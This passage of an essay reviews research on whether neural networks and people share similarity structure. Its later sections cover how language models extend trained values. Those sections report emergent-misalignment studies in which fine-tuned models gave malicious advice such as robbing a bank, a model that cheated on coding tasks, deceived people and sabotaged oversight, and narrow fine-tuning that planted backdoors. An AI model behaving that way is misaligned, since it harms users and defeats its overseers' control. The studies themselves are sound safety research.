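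When Koepke and colleagues had an AI model write detailed captions, agreement between images and text improved until the captions were about 100 to 250 words long, then leveled off. It reached only 51 to 58 percent of the agreement between two image networks when measured by RSA, and 83 to 92 percent when measured by CKA. CKA gives more weight to broad contrasts, where the agreement lies. These scores are corrected for chance, so there is real agreement on the overall arrangement. Gröger and colleagues' correction mostly removed the evidence that the agreement grows as models become more capable.

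To check whether the original trend had continued, Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including newer ones, on the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures. Models that did better on tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic no longer agreed more with the image network. But the trend partly continued when they measured capability by how well a model predicts text or completes everyday scenarios. They kept the image side fixed, so better image networks might allow further progress, although four sizes of the same image network gave the same result.

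Koepke and colleagues describe their findings with the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term *Umwelt*, the world as a particular creature perceives it. A tick perceives differences in temperature, for example, and a bat perceives echoes. The researchers' account is close to Dreyfus's view that a learner's body shapes the similarities it finds, except that the kind of input, such as pixels or words, takes the place of the body. The findings also limit his view, because networks without bodies agree with one another quite well when they receive the same kind of input.

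### Different eyes, same task

Laakso and Cottrell asked whether species with different senses represent colors alike if they learn the same task. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, ran a modern version of this experiment with world models, which predict how an action will change an environment. They trained identical prediction networks on five simulated environments, including a maze, a rope and an object that had to be pushed into place. Each prediction network received its input through a different image network, which stayed fixed during training.

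The prediction networks generally grew more alike during training when their image networks were transformers, the most common design for large models today. Their similarity usually dropped at first and then recovered, so it did not simply carry over from the image networks. Li and colleagues could also swap layers between several of the prediction networks with limited loss of performance. But the prediction network that received its input through ResNet, an older convolutional design, hardly converged with the others.

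The ResNet version was much worse than the others at pushing objects, succeeding 26 percent of the time compared with 68 to 90 percent. But in the maze it succeeded 76 percent of the time, slightly more often than three of the versions with transformer image networks, which scored 72 to 74 percent. Its representations in the maze were still the least similar to those of the most successful network. Training on the same task often brings networks closer together, but doing that task about equally well does not guarantee that they share similarities.

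### What the patterns stand for

In July 2026, Landau and Keren argued in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that even perfect agreement between two networks would not show that they represent reality, or establish what they represent. Their argument draws on a problem that Fodor raised in 1987. Suppose a state occurs in a system whenever it encounters a dog, but also when it encounters a horse in bad light. We would like to say that the state means "dog" and that the system is mistaken about the horse. But the state correlates equally well with "dog or badly lit horse", and if that is what it means, the system made no mistake.

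A second network that responds in the same way does not help decide between the two readings, because both fit it too. All the measures of similarity compare patterns of response, so none can determine what the patterns mean. The underdetermination claim therefore also applies to the meaning of a network's internal states. Laakso and Cottrell's answer to Fodor and Lepore is limited in the same way, because it explains how to compare two arrangements but not what they are arrangements of.

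Landau and Keren suggest looking at what a state does for the system. On theories that tie meaning to function, a state means "dog" if it helps the system succeed by responding to dogs. Some of these theories require an evolutionary history, which AI systems lack, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea allows learning and feedback to play the same role. Researchers would then have to trace how later parts of a network use a state and how that use contributes to success or failure.

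The critique is effective against the claim that networks are discovering the one true structure of reality. It is less effective against the more modest claim that they develop similar internal structures, which Landau and Keren accept. Only the modest claim matters for Dreyfus's claim about disagreement between networks, which concerns whether they respond alike to new cases. But inferring that networks share a concept such as "harm" requires knowing what their matching internal states represent.

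### Similar in what respect?

Merleau-Ponty's red house resembles other houses in one respect and a fire engine in another. Researchers who compare networks face the same problem, because they have to decide which similarities count. One measure is based on agreement about broad categories, another on near neighbors, and another on exact distances. "Networks are converging" can be true by one measure and false by another, so the claim is incomplete unless the measure is specified.

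The choice of items matters as much. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that RSA can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about how a system works. In the tank legend, for example, one network could detect tanks and another sunshine, each with a single unit that is either on or off. Every tank in the original photographs appears in sunshine, so the two networks produce identical distances and score a perfect 1 on both RSA and CKA. A photograph of a tank on a cloudy day would distinguish the networks, but the collection doesn't contain one.

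Large and varied collections make such coincidences less likely, but they contain few unusual cases. If one input in 10,000 is of some unusual kind, a random sample of 1,024 has about a 90 percent chance of containing none. Even if the sample includes one, total disagreement about it lowers the average score by only about 0.001.

Evidence also suggests that networks agree less on less familiar inputs. Bangachev and colleagues compared how language models and other text networks represent common English words, and found more agreement on the more frequent ones. Their results suggest that the error in a representation shrinks with the square root of the word's frequency, so a word that is 100 times rarer has about ten times the error. They expect hardly any agreement on inputs far outside the training distribution, and note that other researchers already use this lack of agreement to detect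 such inputs.

Separately trained networks usually don't differ completely on new, ordinary inputs of the same kind, which counts against the strongest form of the network-disagreement claim. When six language models from different families read detailed captions of pictures from the same category, their rankings of which pictures were most alike correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. So the Dreyfus brothers' reason for distrusting any single network, that no two generalize similarly, no longer holds in general. It could still hold for unusual inputs, where even the hundred copies of BERT sometimes disagreed widely.

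Agreement among networks is not by itself evidence that they represent similarity as people do. Networks that learn from the same internet data, with similar designs and training methods, could all come to rely on similarities that no person would recognize, as they seem to have done with the fragile patterns behind adversarial examples.

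## Comparing networks with human judgments and brains

Researchers test the human-difference claim directly by asking people and networks the same questions about similarity. A common test is the odd-one-out task, in which a participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two.

### The odd-one-out task

The third object affects how people see the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk. People might pair them if the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not if the third object is wine, which has more in common with milk. Dreyfus pointed out that any two things are alike in countless respects, and here the third object suggests which respect matters. A pair's overall similarity is how often people keep it together across many third objects.

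Researchers often use THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 objects from aardvarks to zucchini. These objects form about 1.06 billion sets of three, far too many to ask about, but 4.7 million human choices are enough to map the similarities. A program gives each object a score on several dozen dimensions, with no score below zero. The similarity s of two objects is the sum of the products of their scores. If the third object is k, the predicted chance that people keep i and j together is

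exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ))

The program adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the human choices as well as possible.

Suppose there are only two dimensions, food and drink. Milk and wine score 1 on both, the tomato scores 1 on food and 0 on drink, and the table scores 0 on both. The similarity is 1 for the tomato and milk, 2 for milk and wine, and 0 for the table and anything else. The formula predicts that people pair the tomato with milk about 58 percent of the time if the third object is the table, but 21 percent if it is the wine.

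Researchers name the dimensions themselves by looking at the objects that score highest on each one and choosing a label that fits, such as "food-related" or "red". People disagree about many of the choices, so even the best possible method would predict only about 67 percent of them, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

### What language models group together

For *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), Du, Fu and colleagues asked each of two models 4.7 million of these questions. They gave ChatGPT-3.5 the names and descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 the pictures. They then mapped each model's choices with 66 dimensions, the same number as in an existing map of human choices.

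Of ChatGPT's 66 dimensions, 31 clearly matched a human one (a correlation above 0.4), and so did 42 of Gemini's. The human map and both models' maps had dimensions for animals, food and vehicles. Only the human map had dimensions for white, red, black and tube-shaped things. The models divided some categories more finely, for example by separating livestock from wild animals. In one set of three objects, people chose by the color red, while the language model chose by whether the objects were protective.

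Both models are now old, but their results count against the claim that a network needs a human body to represent any of the similarities people see. ChatGPT-3.5 had neither a body nor eyes, and nearly half of its dimensions resembled human ones. As with CLIP, though, the match may come from shared instruction, since the model was trained on a great deal of human writing. Larger models still do not fully match human judgments. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that the representations of LLaMA3-70B, a language model, fell short of the 67 percent ceiling in predicting human choices.

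How humanlike a model seems also depends on whether one looks at its answers or its internal activity. Du and colleagues compared both with human similarities for 48 objects. Judged by its answers, Qwen2-VL, which takes pictures, was closer to people than the text model Llama 3.1, with a correlation of 0.70 compared with 0.51. Judged by the distances between internal representations, the order reversed, with 0.42 for Qwen2-VL and 0.49 for Llama. (For Qwen2-VL, the team used only the part of the model that processes images.)

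How closely a model's similarity judgments match people's also depends on how the model is asked. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared similarities from a language model's lists of features, its odd-one-out choices and its direct ratings of pairs. The feature lists explained 78 percent of the variation in the similarities inferred from human odd-one-out choices, but the direct ratings explained only 14 percent. Human answers were much more consistent across tasks than the model's. Newer models may be more consistent, but a single score for how humanlike a model is can still be misleading.

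### The same choice for different reasons

Networks trained on pictures differ from people in another way. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, studied VGG-16, an older network for classifying photographs. It can't answer questions, so they calculated its choices from its internal activity, each time pairing the two most similar pictures. They derived 70 dimensions from 20 million of these choices and 68 from the human choices.

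The network's overall similarities had a correlation of 0.55 with people's. Two experts, who didn't know whether each dimension came from people or a network, then judged whether it was about how things look or what they are. Human dimensions were mostly about what things are, while the network's were more often about looks or a mixture of the two. Even dimensions that seemed to match did so only roughly. On the network's "animal" dimension, some animals scored very low, while cages and wire mesh scored high.

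Mahner and colleagues also found many cases in which the network and people made the same choice on the basis of different dimensions. Such agreement can be a poor guide to what they will choose when the objects change. Suppose the three objects are a lime, a pea and a fire engine. A person might pair the lime with the pea because both are food, and a network might do so because both are round and green. If a green ball replaces the pea and a banana replaces the fire engine, the person pairs the lime with the banana and the network pairs it with the ball.

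The language models that Du and colleagues tested had the opposite bias, relying more than people on what things are and less on how they look. Both results fit the view that the kind of input shapes the similarities a network learns, and combining kinds of input seems to bring those similarities closer to people's. Gemini, which learned from pictures as well as text, matched more human dimensions than ChatGPT. CLIP, which learned from pictures with descriptions, relied on looks more than people do but less than other image networks.

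The dimensions that many image networks share are more humanlike than those found in only a few. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* divided the dimensions of 162 image networks into a more widely shared half and a less shared half. The more shared half predicted 42 percent of human odd-one-out choices and the less shared half predicted 37 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Networks therefore probably become somewhat more humanlike as they converge, but 42 percent is still much closer to chance than to full agreement with people.

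### Smelling a flower, moving the torso

Dreyfus's argument implies that networks should differ from people most where a concept depends on the body. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested a very similar prediction in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They had four language models rate about 4,442 words on 18 qualities and compared the results with human volunteers' ratings. Seven qualities, such as how exciting a word is, did not refer directly to the senses or to movement. Six were about the senses, such as how much one experiences a flower by smelling it, and five were about actions with parts of the body, such as the torso.

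For each quality, the team checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. The table shows how often they did not find lower agreement for the model.

| Kind of quality | All four models together | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Not directly about senses or movement | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

This is the best evidence for Dreyfus among the comparisons with human judgments, because the match declines in the order he would expect. But GPT-4 did much better on the senses than GPT-3.5, which fell short on all six, even though neither model has a body. Models trained on images as well as text were also closer to people on visual qualities. For concepts tied to sight, pictures apparently replace some of what a body would provide. It is less clear what would replace the experience of moving.

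Xu and colleagues asked, for example, how exciting "human beings think each word is". The test therefore measures how well a model predicts human judgments. A model could predict these ratings perfectly and still use different groupings to guide its own behavior.

### Retraining on human judgments

If a network doesn't judge similarity as people do, it may be possible to train it to. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) fitted a simple transformation of a large image network's representations to the human choices on THINGS. The adjusted network, which they call the teacher, predicted 61.7 percent of new human choices. They then used the teacher to judge sets of three photographs from ImageNet, which produced far more examples than they could practically collect from people, and retrained several other image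 networks to reproduce its judgments.

To test the retrained networks, the researchers collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people at three levels. Some sets contained three things of very different kinds, some contained three of the same kind, and some contained two of one kind and one of another. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the human majority.

| Level | Networks before retraining | Networks after retraining | Individual people |
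|---|---|---|---|
| Very different kinds | 36–57 | 66–69 | 62 |
| Same kind | 46–63 | 59–63 | 66 |
| Two of a kind and one other | 70–94 | up to 93 | 89 |

(A network can beat individual people on this score because each person sometimes disagrees with the majority.)

The networks improved most on the broadest comparisons. One network had represented lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colors or backgrounds, but after retraining it represented them close to other animals. In a follow-up study, when a retrained network and one that had not learned the human judgments gave different answers, every person agreed more often with the retrained one.

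Retraining also helped with other tasks. When the networks learned each category from a single labeled picture, their accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. They also did better on new subgroups of familiar categories, and their accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen to mislead networks. Human similarity judgments therefore seem useful for out-of-distribution cases, at least in vision, perhaps because they reflect what things are more than how they look.

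These results contradict the human-difference claim as Dreyfus stated it, because training on millions of human choices largely gave networks humanlike similarity judgments without a humanlike body. He was right that ordinary training often doesn't. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model that handles both images and text, did only about as well as the better image networks had before they were retrained. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores context and differences between individuals and cultures, and that human judgments contain mistakes that a network ideally wouldn't learn.

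### Predicting brain activity

Researchers also compare networks with brain activity, usually measured by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a sign of activity in thousands of small volumes of the brain. For example, a person in the scanner reads a story, and a language model receives the same text. For each small volume, a program finds the weighted sum of the model's internal activity that best matches the fMRI signal, allowing for the few seconds by which blood flow lags brain activity. It then uses the same weights to predict the response to new text. The correlation between predicted and measured activity is the model's brain score.

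Neural networks' representations predict human brain activity surprisingly well, even when the network and the person receive different kinds of input. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* describes evidence that a language model's representations of captions match the brain activity of people looking at the corresponding pictures.

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis suggests that models become more like the brain as they improve. To see whether they do, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*. Several of the studies found that larger models predict brain activity better. In one of them, Antonello and colleagues found that the prediction score rose with the logarithm of a model's size, so each tenfold increase in size raised the score by about the same amount.

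But larger models also represent each word with a longer list of numbers, so the program has more numbers to combine when it looks for a good fit. Lin and colleagues separated this effect from learning by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same design and size. After this correction, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Antonello and colleagues found that longer lists could make predictions worse if the model had not become more capable. Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, an amount a child might encounter, predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions.

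López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence generally supports convergence, though not uniformly. That conclusion seems to overstate the effect of scale. A model with much more knowledge and skill than a child does not seem much more brainlike than one trained on about as many words as a child encounters, so becoming more capable and becoming more brainlike may have little to do with each other.

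The size of the match also depends on the method of comparison. Du and colleagues used the dimensions from human choices, from ChatGPT and from Gemini to explain the brain activity of people looking at pictures. When they compared patterns of similarity, ChatGPT's dimensions did about 60 percent as well as the human ones and Gemini's about 85 percent. When they predicted the activity of each small volume of the brain, ChatGPT's did 90 percent as well and Gemini's nearly 100 percent.

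### What a good prediction proves

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues argued in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023) that high scores of this kind do not show that a network and a brain work in the same way. Like the imaginary detectors of tanks and sunshine, the two can respond to different features and still seem alike if those features occur together in ordinary pictures. For example, if a brain region responds to animals and a network unit responds to greenery, the unit will predict the region's activity fairly well, even for new pictures.

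Bowers and his colleagues recommend experiments that change one feature at a time, for example by showing animals indoors. They say that networks explain few of the results psychologists have obtained this way. A low brain score is still evidence that a network works differently from the brain, since a network that works like the brain should predict the brain's activity. A high score is weaker evidence of similarity, because networks that work quite differently from the brain can also have high scores.

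Metamers, which are inputs that differ physically but get the same response from a system, provide a sharper test. For example, the mango network with a weight of 0.5 for color and 0.5 for softness outputs 0.5 for both a rock-hard brown mango and a mushy green one, which any shopper could tell apart. A network's metamers can therefore be the reverse of adversarial examples, which look the same to people but get different responses from the network.

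Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated metamers for networks that recognize images or sounds by adjusting an artificial input until a chosen stage of the network responded almost exactly as it did to a natural picture or recording. If the network ignored only the differences that people ignore, people should have recognized the metamer. People often couldn't recognize metamers generated from the later stages at all. Changes to the networks made their metamers easier to recognize, but the networks still differed greatly from people.

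Other networks often failed to recognize these inputs too, generally the same ones that people could not recognize. So each network ignores some differences that neither people nor other networks ignore. This supports the network-disagreement claim for very unusual inputs. A network's brain score also had little to do with how recognizable its metamers were, as one would expect from Bowers's argument.

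### People disagree too

All these comparisons treat human similarity judgments as a single standard, but people differ from one another. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues collected similarity ratings and feature judgments for a range of words and estimated how many versions of each concept exist in the population. They found at least ten to thirty, even for common nouns. If ten versions were equally common, two people picked at random would share one only 10 percent of the time. Participants strongly overestimated how many others shared their meaning.

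A network that differs from the average person may therefore still be within the human range. The comparison by Xu and colleagues allows for this by measuring models against the agreement between individuals. But a network's differences aren't all harmless just because people also differ from one another. People may disagree about how similar two birds are, but they would all reject a patch of noise that a network treats as a bird. If people wrongly assume that other people share their concepts, they may easily assume the same about a machine that uses their words.

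### From similar actions to values

An AI system that judges similarity much as people do might learn human values more easily, though even a close match would not amount to having good goals. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether such a match helps in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They wrote descriptions of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for a cup of coffee. People rated each action from 0 to 100 for morality and nine other qualities, including honesty, fairness and compassion. Others rated the similarity of all 1,225 pairs of actions.

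A simple learning program then received a fixed table of similarities between the actions. In each of 1,000 rounds, it chose one of ten actions from a set of 25 and received the human rating, with a little noise, as its reward. The researchers then tested it on the other 25 actions without further learning, so it had to judge each new action by its similarity to the old ones.

The similarities in the table can change which action the program selects. As a simplified example, suppose stealing the quarter is rated 10, paying for the coffee is rated 70, and the new action is refusing to pay a taxi driver after a ride. If the table lists this action as 80 percent similar to the theft and 20 percent similar to the purchase, the program predicts a rating of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 70 = 22. If the percentages are reversed, it predicts 58 and may well select cheating the driver.

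Wynn and colleagues tried similarity tables from 20 language models. The program generally did better on new actions when its table was closer to the human one. The correlation between this closeness and the program's average reward was 0.63 for morality, 0.41 for honesty and 0.35 for fairness. For morality, the similarities between old and new actions mattered more than those among the old ones. Dreyfus also located the problem in how a learner connects a new case with its examples.

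As a check, the team also made a table based only on the length of the descriptions, which rates refusing to pay the driver as more like buying coffee than like stealing. In 1,000 rounds of new actions, the program chose immoral actions about 438 times with the length table, compared with 18 times with the human table.

Difficulty was the exception among the ten qualities. More humanlike tables from language models did not significantly help the program predict how hard people would find new actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because difficulty depends so much on the individual. Their explanation fits Yudkowsky's example of "easy to understand", although one exception in ten is weak support for his wider argument. Even for difficulty, the human table itself did much better than the length table.

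The experiment was limited to 50 actions from one collection of examples about justice and to raters who were English speakers in the United States. The new actions were of the same kind as the old ones, so the test provides little evidence about out-of-distribution cases. When nine chat models chose the actions themselves, they almost never picked an immoral one, and the correlation between humanlike similarities and reward fell to 0.1. Developers had probably already trained these models to avoid such actions, which left little room for improvement.

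The program also learned good values only because its rewards came from honest human ratings. If the researchers had reversed the ratings, the same humanlike table would have helped it extend bad values to new actions. For example, after receiving a high reward for stealing a quarter, it would have predicted a high reward for cheating the taxi driver.

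## How language models extend trained values to new cases

Wynn and colleagues gave their learning program a fixed table of similarities, but a language model that learns a value from examples has to supply its own. Researchers can find out which similarities it relies on by pairing the value with an irrelevant feature in the examples, then testing the model on cases where the two are separated, just as the pictures of cats with elephant skin separated shape from texture.

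### Avoiding harm or sending updates

In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on nine language models. In one item, a user chooses between AI assistants for legal work. The model sees four choices in which the user always preferred an assistant that takes care not to harm anyone and sends frequent updates. It then predicts the user's fifth choice.

| | One assistant | The other assistant | User's choice |
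|---|---|---|---|
| Four examples | Avoids harm, sends frequent updates | Corrects past errors, sends few updates | The one that avoids harm |
| New case | Avoids harm, sends few updates | Corrects errors, sends frequent updates | ? |

A user who cares about avoiding harm would choose the first assistant, while one who likes frequent updates would choose the second. Ashkinaze and colleagues built thousands of these items from 11 values, such as justice, honesty and respect for tradition, and 20 pairs of surface features that people had rated as shallow.

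On average, the models followed the value in 30 percent of cases and the surface feature in the rest. Rates ranged from 23 percent for GPT-4.1 mini to 40 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so every model did worse than chance. Larger models followed the value slightly less often than smaller ones. All nine models are now out of date, and newer ones may do better.

Both answers fit every example, so the test illustrates the underdetermination claim. Raising the number of examples from a handful to 40 made almost no difference, as one would expect when the value and the feature go together in every example. As with the yellow gem and the red line, neither answer is plainly wrong, and Ashkinaze and colleagues concede that it isn't always reasonable to expect the value-based one. In the legal item, avoiding harm and correcting errors are rather similar aims, while the difference between frequent and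 rare updates is obvious. One of the examples even suggests that frequent updates help prevent problems.

Nobody gave people this task, so there are no human answers to compare with the models'. In one check, the researchers told people which value a user preferred and asked which assistant the user would pick, and 91 percent of the answers matched the value. In another, people matched descriptions of assistants with the values and features they were meant to show, and were right 98 percent of the time. Both checks gave people information that the models had to infer. The 30 percent result therefore doesn't show that models generalize values differently from people, who might also have concluded that the user likes updates.

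When the models received the same information as the people in the first check, 95 percent of their answers matched the value. They could apply a value they were told, but seldom inferred one from a series of choices. Telling them to follow the user's underlying values raised the share of matching answers only from 30 to 33 percent, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25 percent.

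Pairs of models also gave the same answer in 74 percent of cases. If each model had followed the value in a random 30 percent of cases, they would have agreed about 58 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Models from different developers agreed almost as often as models from the same one. This counts against the network-disagreement claim, even though developers would rather their models didn't have this shared tendency.

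The models learned only from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. The test therefore shows which explanations the models already favored, but not how a model would extend a value it had been trained to hold to new cases.

### Bad code and bank robbery

The best-known evidence about training comes from a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained it further, on 6,000 requests for code, each with an answer that contained security flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

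*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which summarizes the original experiment, reports that the effect did not appear after training on secure code or on insecure code presented as educational. The second control shows that insecure code alone was not enough to produce the effect. The implied intention seems to have made the difference, since someone who gives a user flawed code without mentioning the flaws is careless or malicious, unlike someone who writes it for a class.

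In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI obtained the same effect without fine-tuning on code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about a single subject, such as health, law, personal finance or car maintenance, and then asked it 44 questions on other subjects. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Wrong advice on any of the subjects made the model broadly malicious, while correct advice on the same subjects did not. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurd advice.

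The size of the effect varies a good deal with the model, the training data and the definition of misalignment. Wang and colleagues report that in work by Turner and colleagues, a model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time and coherent answers 99 percent of the time. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples, mild misalignment appeared with 25 percent incorrect health advice, but with code it took 75 percent.

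The effect was also easy to reverse. Training on about 120 examples of secure code cut the misaligned model's rate of malicious answers from well over 10 percent to 0.1 percent. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, cut it to 0.5 percent.

These experiments used artificial data in which nearly every answer was bad. In a more realistic test, Wang and colleagues trained a model that learned to cheat on real coding problems. It deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often, but it did not become broadly malicious.

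### Villains in the training data

The loss of safety training can't fully explain why GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues tested a version of the model that had never had this training. Before fine-tuning, it gave misaligned answers in 7 percent of cases, in a few narrow areas. After fine-tuning on bad advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version.

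They looked for another using a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, each of which is usually inactive. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most in the misaligned models. They strengthened or weakened each one and watched how the answers changed. Ten features strongly influenced misalignment. The strongest, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm.

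Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining, including bad ones. In their account, fine-tuning on bad advice about a subject such as cars strengthens whatever makes that advice more likely, including a villainous character. Because a villain also behaves badly in other areas, the model starts to do so too.

This explanation also suggests why more examples of the same kind don't narrow the effect. Suppose a model could produce the bad car advice in two ways, by imitating a character who is bad in general or by being wrong about cars alone. Suppose also that it favors the first ten to one before fine-tuning, because stories contain many villains and hardly anyone who is trustworthy about everything except brakes. If both fit the examples equally well, the odds will still be ten to one after 6,000 examples, since every example is about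 cars. (Fine-tuning doesn't literally calculate such odds, but it can favor one solution over another in a similar way.)

Later work mostly supports this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models. Strengthening a single feature raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62 percent. They then searched a million web documents for the kind of text behind these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful acts. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned to play a character in one subject kept its traits in others, and that flattery and confident invention spread more strongly than evil did.

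The spread is also fairly regular. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models of different designs on unsafe advice about one subject and measured how often they gave unsafe advice on others. For each pair of subjects, the two rates roughly followed a formula:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes 1. If α is −0.5 and β is 0.6 for medicine and home repairs, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50 percent of medical questions would give them to about 31 percent of repair questions. A model at 84 percent on medical questions would be at about 54 percent on repair questions.

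A similar line fitted all five models, with some exceptions. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, it typically explained about two thirds of the variation in unsafe answers and 94 percent in flattery. Networks from different developers thus extended the same bad examples to a similar degree, which is further evidence against the network-disagreement claim.

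How far the behavior spread also depended on which layers of the network the researchers trained. When they trained only the last three, the slope β for medicine and home repairs was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when they trained only the first three. Developers may therefore be able to limit the spread of an unsafe habit without weakening what the model learns about the trained subject. Flattery, however, spread almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained.

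### A familiar line that nobody intended

Emergent misalignment can seem like encouraging evidence that language models share human concepts. Insecure code, dangerous health advice and bank robbery have little in common on the surface, and the models apparently grouped them because all are bad, a grouping people recognize at once. A network with an alien standard of similarity might have generalized from insecure code to something people consider unrelated, such as answering in rhyme.

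It is also a clear example of unintended generalization. The training examples contained only flawed code and included no requests for advice on robbing banks. A developer who had overlooked some bad examples in a large training set would have had little reason to expect such answers. The two readings are compatible, because a model can generalize in a way that people recognize but nobody intended.

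A learner can also recognize a similarity without generalizing from it. A programmer paid to write sloppy code would probably do so, but would be unlikely to start recommending bank robbery. In most people, a fault in one area spreads to others less than it did in these models. This is only a presumption, because no experiment has put people through comparable training, but it suggests that the models used a human category in a way that a human learner would not.

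The category may also be narrower than "bad" in general. Wang and colleagues found that different training sets produced different kinds of misbehavior. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about control or violate privacy, and models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users more harmful advice. Strengthening the toxic persona led to more illegal suggestions but not to more factual errors. The models seem to have learned several kinds of bad character from fiction and the internet, rather than a single boundary between good and evil.

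Some results are harder to explain as a model simply extending the badness of its training data to new cases. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) lists three further narrow training sets that produced broad misalignment, about obvious lies, malicious fish and German cities. Lies and malice are bad in themselves, but few people would expect training on German cities to cause misbehavior. In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues collected odd cases like this in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, which showed that a small amount of narrow fine-tuning can change a model's behavior in very different contexts. Such cases may make sense once somebody has found the link, but a link found only afterward doesn't help people predict what a model will do.

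### Sixty-six values

Most of this work involved training models on something bad. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) instead asked how the values that developers want affect one another. They took 66 values, such as not telling white lies even to be kind, from the document in which the AI company Anthropic describes how its models should behave. They trained separate copies of four models, each copy on one of 49 of these values, and measured how the training affected all 66. They used two training methods on each model, which gave eight sets of results.

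To measure a value, they used situations in which it conflicts with another and the model has to choose what to do. The score is the share of the possible change that the training brought about:

- if the model follows the value more than before: (new − old) / (1 − old)
- if it follows the value less than before: (new − old) / old

For example, if training on honesty raises a model's score for fairness from 0.4 to 0.7, half of the remaining gap has closed, so the effect is 0.5. If the score falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the effect is −0.25.

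Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these effects before training. The simplest method compared the written descriptions of two values, using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers. The similarity of the descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the effect that training on one value had on the other. The best methods used the models' internal activity and reached a correlation of about 0.45. For one of these methods, the researchers recorded the activity while a model processed answers that followed a value and answers that violated it, and used the difference to represent that value. The highest possible correlation for methods of this kind was 0.89, because they treat the effect of honesty on fairness as equal to the effect of fairness on honesty, and the real effects can differ.

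The descriptions were written for people, but the 0.05 reflects how a text program compared them, so the low figure doesn't show that models relate values to one another in a way that people would not. The program may rate two descriptions as similar because they use similar words, whereas a person might see that warmth and blunt honesty will sometimes conflict. The program also predicted much better when it compared sample answers instead of descriptions. The result shows that developers can't rely on the wording of their values to predict side effects, but testing whether models differ from people in this way would require asking people for their predictions.

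The internal representations also show which values are close together in each model. Liu and colleagues mapped this for all eight combinations of model and training method, and found an average correlation of 0.84 between pairs of maps. Some pairs came from different versions of the same model, but maps from different model families correlated about as strongly. When the researchers used this method to sort a longer list of 266 values, they got four groups that most people would find fairly natural: care for the user's feelings and relationships, rigor, concern for society, and integrity.

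This result extends the convergence between separately trained networks to values. It is weaker evidence about behavior than the 0.84 suggests, because a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in how training effects rank. Two models could therefore have nearly identical maps and still differ in how a trained value spreads.

The maps seem to have a practical use. Liu and colleagues trained 64 versions of one model, each on a different set of six values, then inserted text that violated those values into each version's conversations. Versions whose values were closer together on the map tended to return to them more reliably (a correlation of 0.43).

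### More like each other than like people

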